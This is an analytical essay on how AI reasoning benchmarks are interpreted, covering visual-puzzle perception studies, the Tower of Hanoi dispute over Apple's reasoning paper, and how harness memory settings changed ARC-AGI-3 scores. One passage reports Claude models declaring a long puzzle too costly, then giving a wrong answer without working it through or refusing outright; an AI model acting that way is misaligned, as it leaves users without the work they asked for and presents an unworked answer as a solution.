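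Wang and colleagues then had the stronger GPT-4o describe the ACRE images for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. LLaVA's score rose 60.5 points to 82.5%, closing most of the 71-point gap with GPT-4o, which scored 93% working alone. This is the paper's most convincing result, because it shows that LLaVA could do most of the reasoning ACRE requires, an ability that the test with pictures had almost completely hidden. The paper does not test the reverse, with LLaVA describing the images and GPT-4o reasoning. If sight is the bottleneck, GPT-4o should do badly with only LLaVA's descriptions.

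Wang and colleagues go too far in attributing the gains from a model's own descriptions solely to better perception. Their reason is that the descriptions contain no comparisons between images, but writing them also gives the model more text in which to work, which can raise a score by itself. The model can also do some of the reasoning while describing a single image. Calling a group of cells "a hollow square with a dot inside" selects the features worth noticing, which may be half the solution to an ARC puzzle. The risk is smaller for ACRE, where the model must still solve the causal puzzle after listing the objects and the state of the board.

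### Which step failed first?

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find out where each failed attempt went wrong. They divided the task into four steps: seeing the demonstrations, inferring the rule, seeing the test image, and applying the rule. Because an early mistake tends to spoil everything after it, they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. By this count, perception caused more than 80% of the failures when models had only the images. These are the figures for GPT-4o, from samples of 100 Bongard-LOGO puzzles and 50 Mini-ARC puzzles:

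| First step to fail | Bongard-LOGO, images only | Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | Mini-ARC, images only | Mini-ARC, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the demonstrations | 25 | 10 | 38 | 22 |
| Inferring the rule | 5 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Seeing the test image | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Applying the rule | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| None (solved) | 62 | 73 | 6 | 13 |

The rule favours perception because perception comes first. A student who misreads an exam question and also doesn't know the answer would count only as having misread it. The Bongard-LOGO figures show this. With descriptions, GPT-4o misperceived the demonstrations in 15 fewer puzzles but failed to infer the puzzle's rule in 7 more. If its results on the other puzzles stayed the same, it couldn't find the rule in nearly half of the puzzles it no longer misperceived.

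The Mini-ARC results allow a rough estimate of how much perfect perception would improve GPT-4o's score. With descriptions, GPT-4o perceived the demonstrations correctly in 28 of the 50 puzzles and solved 13 of those, or 46%. If it did equally well on the rest, perceiving every demonstration correctly would raise its score from 12% to about 46%. More than half the puzzles would still be unsolved, even though perception accounted for 39 of the original 44 failures, so perception was the first obstacle in most cases but not the only one. It came closer to being the only obstacle on ACRE, where LLaVA, using GPT-4o's descriptions, made 9 errors in 50 puzzles, all of them in inferring the rule.

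An evaluator can reduce this bias by continuing past the first slip. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents a checker for logical proofs that tolerates small deviations in form and looks for the first substantive error. The paper reports that models often had a good strategy for a proof but carried it out badly. For visual puzzles, the equivalent would be to correct the model's description and let it continue.

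### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were already old when Wang and colleagues published, but somewhat newer models had the same trouble with pictures. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-style puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle was presented either as a picture or as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, with each number representing a colour. The models had to produce the grid and state the rule, and the researchers judged whether it was the rule the puzzle's designers intended.

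| Model | Correct grids from text | Correct grids from pictures | Correct grids from pictures, with Python | Intended rule from pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw pictures, got 73% of the grids right. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had also found that a version of GPT-4 with vision did much worse than the text-only version.

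A tester who used only pictures would have thought that o3 could hardly reason about grids. The last column shows that the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the grid's size, and they had to give their answers as rows of numbers, while people used an editing tool. Python helped o3 read the picture by letting it use image-processing software.

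Scores on the text version can mislead in the opposite direction. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers were meant to be arbitrary labels, so the text format gave the model a false clue that a picture would not contain. When o3 worked from text with Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The figure for people is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of people's rules. Beger and colleagues also concede that nobody has checked whether people would use such shortcuts if they had to work from the numbers.

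Millière and Rathkopf would point out that an unusual rule isn't a bad one if it keeps working. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open models as text. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of this inconsistency must come from rules that fit the demonstrations by accident. Some could come from slips, since a model that knew the rule and applied it correctly nine times in ten would get all ten grids right only 35% of the time.

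### What the ARC-AGI-2 scores change

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, came out in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% that May, according to the paper that introduced the set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the year, the winning entry in the annual competition had reached 24%, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% with a harness that made it revise its answers. Beger and colleagues report that reasoning models have overtaken people on the original ARC.

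Failure on these puzzles is therefore no longer evidence that AI systems can't do this kind of reasoning, whatever caused the earlier failures. The rise in scores doesn't prove that Wang and colleagues were right about those failures, because newer models differ from GPT-4o in both reasoning and vision. Their explanation also never applied directly to most of the famous scores, since nearly all ARC evaluations give the model numbers instead of pictures, as Beger and colleagues note. Rows of numbers can cause a different reading problem, because cells that touch vertically in the grid end up far apart in the text.

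High scores may partly reflect practice with the format. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues noticed that it called the number 3 "green", which matches ARC's colour coding, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC data, but couldn't estimate how much this helped. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, which they take as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the digits. However, the symbols may also split into tokens differently, so some of the drop may come from trouble reading the input. Testing several sets of symbols would be an easy way to help separate the two explanations.

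A high score on numerical input is also weak evidence of how well a model sees. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found that leading models still undercounted objects in pictures, and missed a larger share of them as scenes became more crowded. When following a path through an image, they tended to go wrong at the start. When they couldn't tell whether two things differed, they defaulted to "same". Writing code let them solve many of the feature-matching tasks, but of the three agents tested, only Claude Fable 5 made progress on following paths, and none could count tangled loops.

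### Is perception a peripheral?

The answer depends partly on what the puzzle is meant to measure. Chollet and colleagues assume that all test-takers already have some basic knowledge, including what an object is, and want to measure how well they cope with a new rule. For them, trouble picking out objects is a peripheral failure, like Viki's trouble with her lips and tongue. Beger and colleagues consider thinking in terms of objects part of the humanlike abstraction they want to measure, so for them the same trouble counts as missing cognition.

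Seeing and reasoning are also hard to separate because people go back and forth between them. Six coloured cells might be one rectangle or two lines, and often you can tell which only from the rule. Someone whose first idea fails will look at the grid again and group the cells differently. Wang and colleagues' models could in principle do this too, since they still had the images in the second stage, but the descriptions had already committed them to one way of seeing each grid.

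A practical test is whether someone who doesn't know the question could make the repair. Anyone can spell out "strawberry" without knowing which letter the tester will ask about, so the spelling is clearly a peripheral. Someone could also list the colour of every cell in a grid without seeing the rest of the puzzle. But the more someone describing the grid picks out the shapes that matter, the more of the puzzle they have already solved.

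## Did reasoning models fail the Tower of Hanoi, or run out of output space?

The Tower of Hanoi takes only a few sentences to describe, but its solution can run to thousands of moves, unlike a coloured grid, which can be hard for a model to read but has a short answer. A model that fails the puzzle may not know the method, may make a mistake along the way, or may run out of output space. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others to argue that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. Other researchers were still testing that claim in January 2026.

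### Four puzzles of adjustable difficulty

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles that can be made harder step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The number of disks, checkers, blocks or pairs sets the difficulty.

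"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answer without a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored about zero. Gary Marcus notes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude got less than 80% of its answers right with seven disks and almost none with eight.

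Two other results surprised the researchers. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones and left most of their token budget unused. They also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt supplied a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models don't develop general problem-solving abilities and have trouble carrying out exact steps.

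Shojaee and colleagues kept these conclusions in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference, but after criticism of the preprint they removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also repeated the supplied-algorithm test on Checker Jumping and ran one model with no randomness in its choice of tokens.

### How long the answers are

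To move a stack of N disks, you move the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so a stack of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves.

The table below uses the estimate of 10 tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The last two columns give the chance of a perfect answer if a model gets each move right 99.9% or 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent.

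| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect answers at 99.9% per move | Perfect answers at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | 4% |

A budget of 64,000 tokens fits the 12-disk answer but not the 13-disk one. No model could have written out the 15-disk answer, so including that size in the preprint was a mistake. But most models collapsed at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the budget.

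### Running out of room, or giving up

Lawsen's comment was the most popular reply to the Apple paper. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later said that the piece was meant as a joke, according to The Decoder. Marcus, by then the Apple paper's best-known defender, emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and pointed to mathematical errors in the comment. The comment still raised two sound objections, about the oversized towers and some impossible river crossings, and the Apple team dropped both sets of puzzles.

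Its main argument held up less well. The first draft assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the output budget at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and concedes that the models failed well before reaching it.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blame the output limit. They estimate 8 tokens per move, so that a 13-disk solution slightly exceeds the limit, and say that this matches the reported failures. It doesn't, because models failed with eight disks, which need only 255 moves, as Marcus replied in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. A model that ran out of space would also get the early moves right and then stop, but Shojaee and colleagues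 found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

A better version of the argument is that models stop working through the puzzle because they predict that the answer will be too long. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan describes rerunning the Tower of Hanoi test and reading the models' outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong answer without working through it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try.

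This would explain why the chains of thought got shorter. It also fits a result that puzzled the Apple team: Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. An early mistake would be expected if Claude had stopped working out the moves. Under METR's guidelines, this would probably count as a spurious failure, since a firmer prompt might fix it. However, the drop in effort was weakest in Claude and strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini, and OpenAI doesn't show o3-mini's full reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether it stopped for the same reason. Chan also saw the behaviour only with nine or more disks, which leaves the failures at eight unexplained.

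To avoid long outputs, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one had ended. The model's success rate still fell sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory, they did worse and began to struggle with only four disks. They rarely broke the rules but moved the same disks back and forth without making progress.

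*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle and see the resulting position. It used no more than eight disks, so length couldn't be the problem. Working move by move didn't delay the collapse either.

These experiments are strong evidence against the output limit as the cause of failure at eight disks. They are weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason, which is partly how Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret their result. A model still has to get all 255 moves right, however many requests they are split across. Starting from the middle of a puzzle may also be harder than continuing, because the model has to work out again where it was in the plan.

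### Small errors that add up

A model could have the right method and plenty of output space and still fail, because a long answer allows many chances for error. Khan and colleagues object that the Apple paper never compares its results with what accumulated errors alone would produce. The published figures allow a rough comparison.

If Claude solved 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, it got about 99.8% of moves right. At that rate it should have solved 64% of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. Its first mistakes should also have been spread fairly evenly over the 255 moves, averaging around move 120, much later than the Apple team typically saw. A constant error rate therefore can't explain the collapse. Either Claude's moves became less reliable when it had an extra disk to keep track of, or it changed its approach.

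DeepSeek-R1 fits the explanation better. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies that it got 99.3% of moves right. At that rate, it would solve 3% of nine-disk puzzles, or less than one in 25 attempts. A chart of the results would show a sharp drop even though the model's accuracy per move had not changed.

Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that long answers fail because software picks each token partly at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at *temperature* zero, which makes it always take the most likely token. It collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but errors can still accumulate without random sampling because the most likely token can be wrong.

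The computational linguist msukhareva objects in *On Illusion of Thinking* that moves aren't independent, since a solver who has found the pattern should find later moves easier. This is true of a person who notices the pattern and sticks to it. But dependence can also hurt a model, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides the cleanest test of accumulated errors. It keeps the puzzle at 10 disks and asks for more and more of the opening moves, so the answer gets longer while the puzzle stays the same size. It also shuffles the disk labels so that models can't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched a mathematical model in which small random errors build up. The same mathematical model fitted results on a different task, picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without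 taking two adjacent ones, even though the prompt spelled out the algorithm. The good fit doesn't rule out other causes, but it shows that accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning.

Very high accuracy on single tokens may be a poor guide to whether whole answers are correct. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes training Mamba models, which have a different design from transformers, on puzzles with up to eight disks and then testing them on puzzles with 12. All the models got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but the share of puzzles they solved varied from one training run to the next.

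### The river crossings

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With three seats in the boat, at most five pairs can get across, but the preprint included larger groups. The scoring therefore counted a model as wrong even if it correctly said the puzzle was impossible.

Even with those cases removed, the models were already failing with three pairs. That puzzle has an 11-move solution, and Claude's first mistake came around move four. Neither an output limit nor accumulated slips can explain this. Even a model that got each move right only 90% of the time would solve the puzzle about 31% of the time.

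Shojaee and colleagues print some of Claude's reasoning about a puzzle with just two pairs. Claude rejected several legal moves because it thought they broke the rule about agents, then accepted a solution that did break the rule and declared it perfect. Claude was given the rules and had plenty of output space, so this looks like a failure of cognition.

But not all reasoning models share this failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it had little trouble with three pairs in a two-seat boat, the puzzle Claude failed to solve. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and four seats, which is fairly easy because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where the solution is much shorter but few sequences of moves work.

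The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles. The Apple team suggested that models did badly on River Crossing because larger examples are rare on the web. Chan found that solutions for three pairs are easy to find there, usually under the names "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", and that models did much better when the prompt used those names. The models sometimes gave the right answer even though their written reasoning had failed to reach it. This suggests that some of their successes came from memory, which gives the Apple team's explanation some support.

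### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable figures. Lawsen concludes that the Apple test failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing".

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer tried something similar with River Crossing. When OpenAI's o4-mini could only write text, it failed with five pairs and three seats, and sometimes called such puzzles "logically impossible" even though they can be solved. With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle by searching through the possible moves, and then solved 20 pairs with four seats. This larger puzzle has the same easy ferrying solution that Gemini found without any tools, although Khan and colleagues present it as far harder than the ones the models had failed.

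The comparison between GPT-4o and o4-mini is more informative. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also had Python and solved the small puzzles. With 20 pairs, it ran a plausible but faulty plan and submitted the result. The first plan o4-mini tried was also faulty, but it used Python to test the plan, saw that it failed and found another. Both models had the same tool, so the difference came from how they used it. This is only one worked example, though, so it doesn't show how often either model succeeds.

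Zhao Song and colleagues (2025) repeated the Apple puzzles more systematically in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, giving models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for storing intermediate results. With these tools, reasoning models beat their non-reasoning versions at every level of difficulty, so the Apple paper's pattern of three regimes depended on the models having no tools.

The Apple team and Marcus both reply with the example of a student who objects to doing integration by hand because software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are all over the web, so a model can reproduce one without understanding it. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, but it is weaker against the evidence from o4-mini, which had to notice that its own plan was wrong.

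Marcus also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what the models understand. He argues that people invented computers to do long calculations without mistakes, so a machine that can't follow a known procedure for 255 moves is a step backwards, even if many people would fail too. He points out that a patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, and that Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957. He also warns that a model that does well with six disks gives "the illusion of mastery" before it fails at eight.

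Chan answers that he would also write a script rather than list 1,023 moves by hand, and that intelligence includes knowing when to do so. He and Marcus are partly talking about different systems. Marcus accepts that a model with a code interpreter meets his standard on this puzzle, and calls this a victory for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. He is right about the reliability of the model alone, but its errors don't show that it can't reason, just as slips in long division don't show that a person can't.

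### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

The Apple team supplied the algorithm to separate finding a solution from executing it. Since it didn't help, they inferred that models have trouble with execution too. Chan's simpler explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm, so supplying it added nothing, and the hard part was still carrying out hundreds of steps.

The Apple team answered that the algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in their appendix leads directly to the solution, although a model following it has to keep track of several unfinished subtasks at once. The Checker Jumping algorithm works by trying every possible move and backing up whenever it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have to search for the solution, so Checker Jumping was a poor test of whether models can execute a known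 plan.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues separate the two more carefully. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every step, the prompt specified which words to look up, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be one of execution.

Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. This is partly because the chance of a mistake accumulates with each step. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. A gain that barely shows on a test of single steps can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

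But the models' accuracy per step also fell as they went on. Sinha and colleagues found that this was only partly because the text was getting longer. When they put mistakes into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before each answer largely fixed it. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 could execute more than 1,000 steps in a single answer.

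In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model gave one move per request. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a simple rule: move the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, counted each remaining answer as a vote, and repeated the request until one move was a few votes ahead of the others. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

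Voting works well because independent mistakes are seldom the same. Suppose a model picks the right move 99.8% of the time, roughly Claude's rate with seven disks, and the software waits until one move leads by three votes. Even if all the wrong votes went to the same move, that move would win only about once in 124 million decisions. Without voting, the model would have a 50% chance of making a mistake within about 350 moves. Voting fails if the model consistently makes the same mistake in the same position, because the wrong move would then win the vote.

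This is strong evidence that accumulated errors aren't a fixed barrier. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini can plan a million-step task, since the researchers supplied the rule and their software kept track of the disks. The rule also needs much less memory than the algorithm in the Apple prompt. And the model saw none of its earlier answers except the last accepted move, so its own mistakes had little chance to mislead it.

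### Which failures each explanation covers

| Puzzle | Most likely reason for failure |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks or more | The answer doesn't fit in the output |
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 to 12 disks | Errors accumulate, and at least Claude stops working through the moves |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | Errors in execution, which for Claude became more frequent as the puzzle grew |
| River Crossing, 6 pairs or more with three seats | The puzzle has no solution |
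| River Crossing, 3 pairs | Some models can't apply the rules consistently |

Only the failure in the 13-disk row is strictly due to a lack of output space. At eight disks, the model failed to execute a procedure without help. That counts as missing cognition if the tester wants to measure unaided execution, but it is poor evidence that the model can't find a solution. The critics hardly looked at Checker Jumping, where models collapsed with four checkers of each colour. That puzzle takes 24 moves, so the output limit can't explain the collapse.

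All of these results come from models released by January 2026. Current models can do far longer tasks, such as the hours-long software tasks in METR's tests, but an agent doing them can run programs and correct its mistakes. Dai and Fan's counting test is closer to the Tower of Hanoi without tools, and its results suggest that current models may still lose their place in a long procedure. Counting is an imperfect comparison, though, because a model solving the Tower of Hanoi can keep its place by writing down where the disks are after every move.

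## How much of an agent's score belongs to its harness?

A model that plays a game for hundreds of moves depends on its harness more than a model that answers a single question, because the harness controls how much of its own past the model can see. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026. The same model could score close to zero or close to 100% on some of them, depending on the harness.

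### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduces 135 small games. They are the successors to the coloured-grid puzzles of François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. In one game, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the goal is to reproduce a pattern in the corner. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

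ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the agent takes, then squaring the ratio. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the level scores 25%. If the agent takes 50, the level scores 4%, and the harness stops any agent that needs more than five times the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so longer thinking doesn't lower the score.

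Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An agent that finishes only the first two levels, taking twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, scores (1 × 25% + 2 × 25%) / 15 = 5% for the game. If it matched the baseline on both levels, it would still score only 20%.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on another 55, the *semi-private* set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. Scores on the public games are easier to inflate because anyone can tune a harness to them. ARC Prize itself released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. It is also unclear which set is harder. The launch paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.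 Scores are therefore only safe to compare within the same set.

### From 0.0% to 97.1%

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. An agent could get 0.5% by finishing the first of five levels at human speed in one game out of 13 and failing everything else.

The models played in a deliberately plain harness with no tools. The prompt contained only a statement that they were playing a game, an instruction to try to win, directions for replying, and the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

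ARC Prize had also hired researchers to build better harnesses. The researchers worked with three public games, and ARC Prize then tested their harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the plain harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with both harnesses. ARC Prize describes a later competition entry as similar to the Duke harness. That entry turns the state of the game into Python variables, and the model plays by writing and running code, looking at the result and trying again.

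The first of ARC Prize's two conclusions was that neither the models' perception of the boards nor the format of the input was holding them back, since a model with the right strategy could win using the same input. This is only partly convincing. Opus 4.6 could evidently get what it needed from the data in TR87, but a program that picks objects out of a grid may spare the model from reading the grid itself. The inference also leaves out memory, which turned out to matter a lot.

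The second conclusion was that specially built harnesses are a poor way to measure progress, because their gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. BP35 supports this, but the harness did help with TR87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with.

ARC Prize has a better reason for leaving such harnesses off its official leaderboard, which is that it wants to test how well a system copes with something nobody prepared it for, like a person who has never heard of the games. If a harness were full of human advice about exploring grid worlds, the score would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote it. ARC Prize lists those results on a separate community leaderboard. It also expects the most general ideas to be built into the models eventually, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, an outside technique until OpenAI built it into its first reasoning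 model.

### What the replays seemed to show

In spring 2026, the best scores were still below 1%. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the public games and found three recurring kinds of error. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and scored 0%.

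The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves on that theory. Models also finished levels without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It could finish that level despite the error, but the second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and Opus never recovered.

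ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

These look like failures of cognition. The models had the information and drew the wrong conclusions from it, or none.

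### The missing memory

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

The harness kept Sol's replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. Sol had a record of its moves and a few brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

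The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 boards would fit. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, the model would lose the record of its early experiments and any notes it had made about them.

OpenAI changed both settings to match the ones it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. *Compaction* replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, whereas the official harness cuts off the beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI doesn't report a score for each setting alone, so their separate effects are unclear.

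The two settings tell the model nothing about the games, and they make the comparison with people fairer, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Sol's 38.3% is therefore much closer to ordinary human performance than it looks against the official baseline of 100%.

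### Were the errors really errors of reasoning?

OpenAI's finding casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's diagnosis. A player who forgot her reasoning after every move might well keep returning to theories she had already rejected, as GPT-5.5 did. She might also finish one level and be unable to apply its lessons to the next. The replays accurately recorded these mistakes but, like any log, couldn't establish their cause.

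Lost memory is a poorer explanation for what Opus did, because a model that sticks to a wrong theory has evidently remembered it. Opus also failed to understand what the bucket was for within six moves, long before any boards would have dropped out of view. It may not even have lost its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

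GPT-5.5's case is also less clear than it seems. The model didn't reveal its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize studied it in a mode that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly. If the harness carried those descriptions forward, GPT-5.5 had more memory in the replays than in the official test, and forgetting would explain fewer of its mistakes.

To settle this, someone would have to rerun GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with their reasoning retained and see which errors disappear. OpenAI's published test covers only Sol, which was already a much better player, but it does show that nobody should have read the sub-1% scores of OpenAI's models as a measure of reasoning alone.

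Chollet largely accepted the criticism. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but had no objection to general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparing companies with different settings could be unfair, but considered such comparisons acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

The Decoder's headline comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% seems to mix scores from different sets of games. Sol's score is for the public games, while Opus 5's appears to be an official score, which would make it a result on the semi-private ones.

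### Two setups for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize began reporting two scores when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the *Standard* harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the company's own features for managing context. For Astra, these preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and compact long conversations.

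ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
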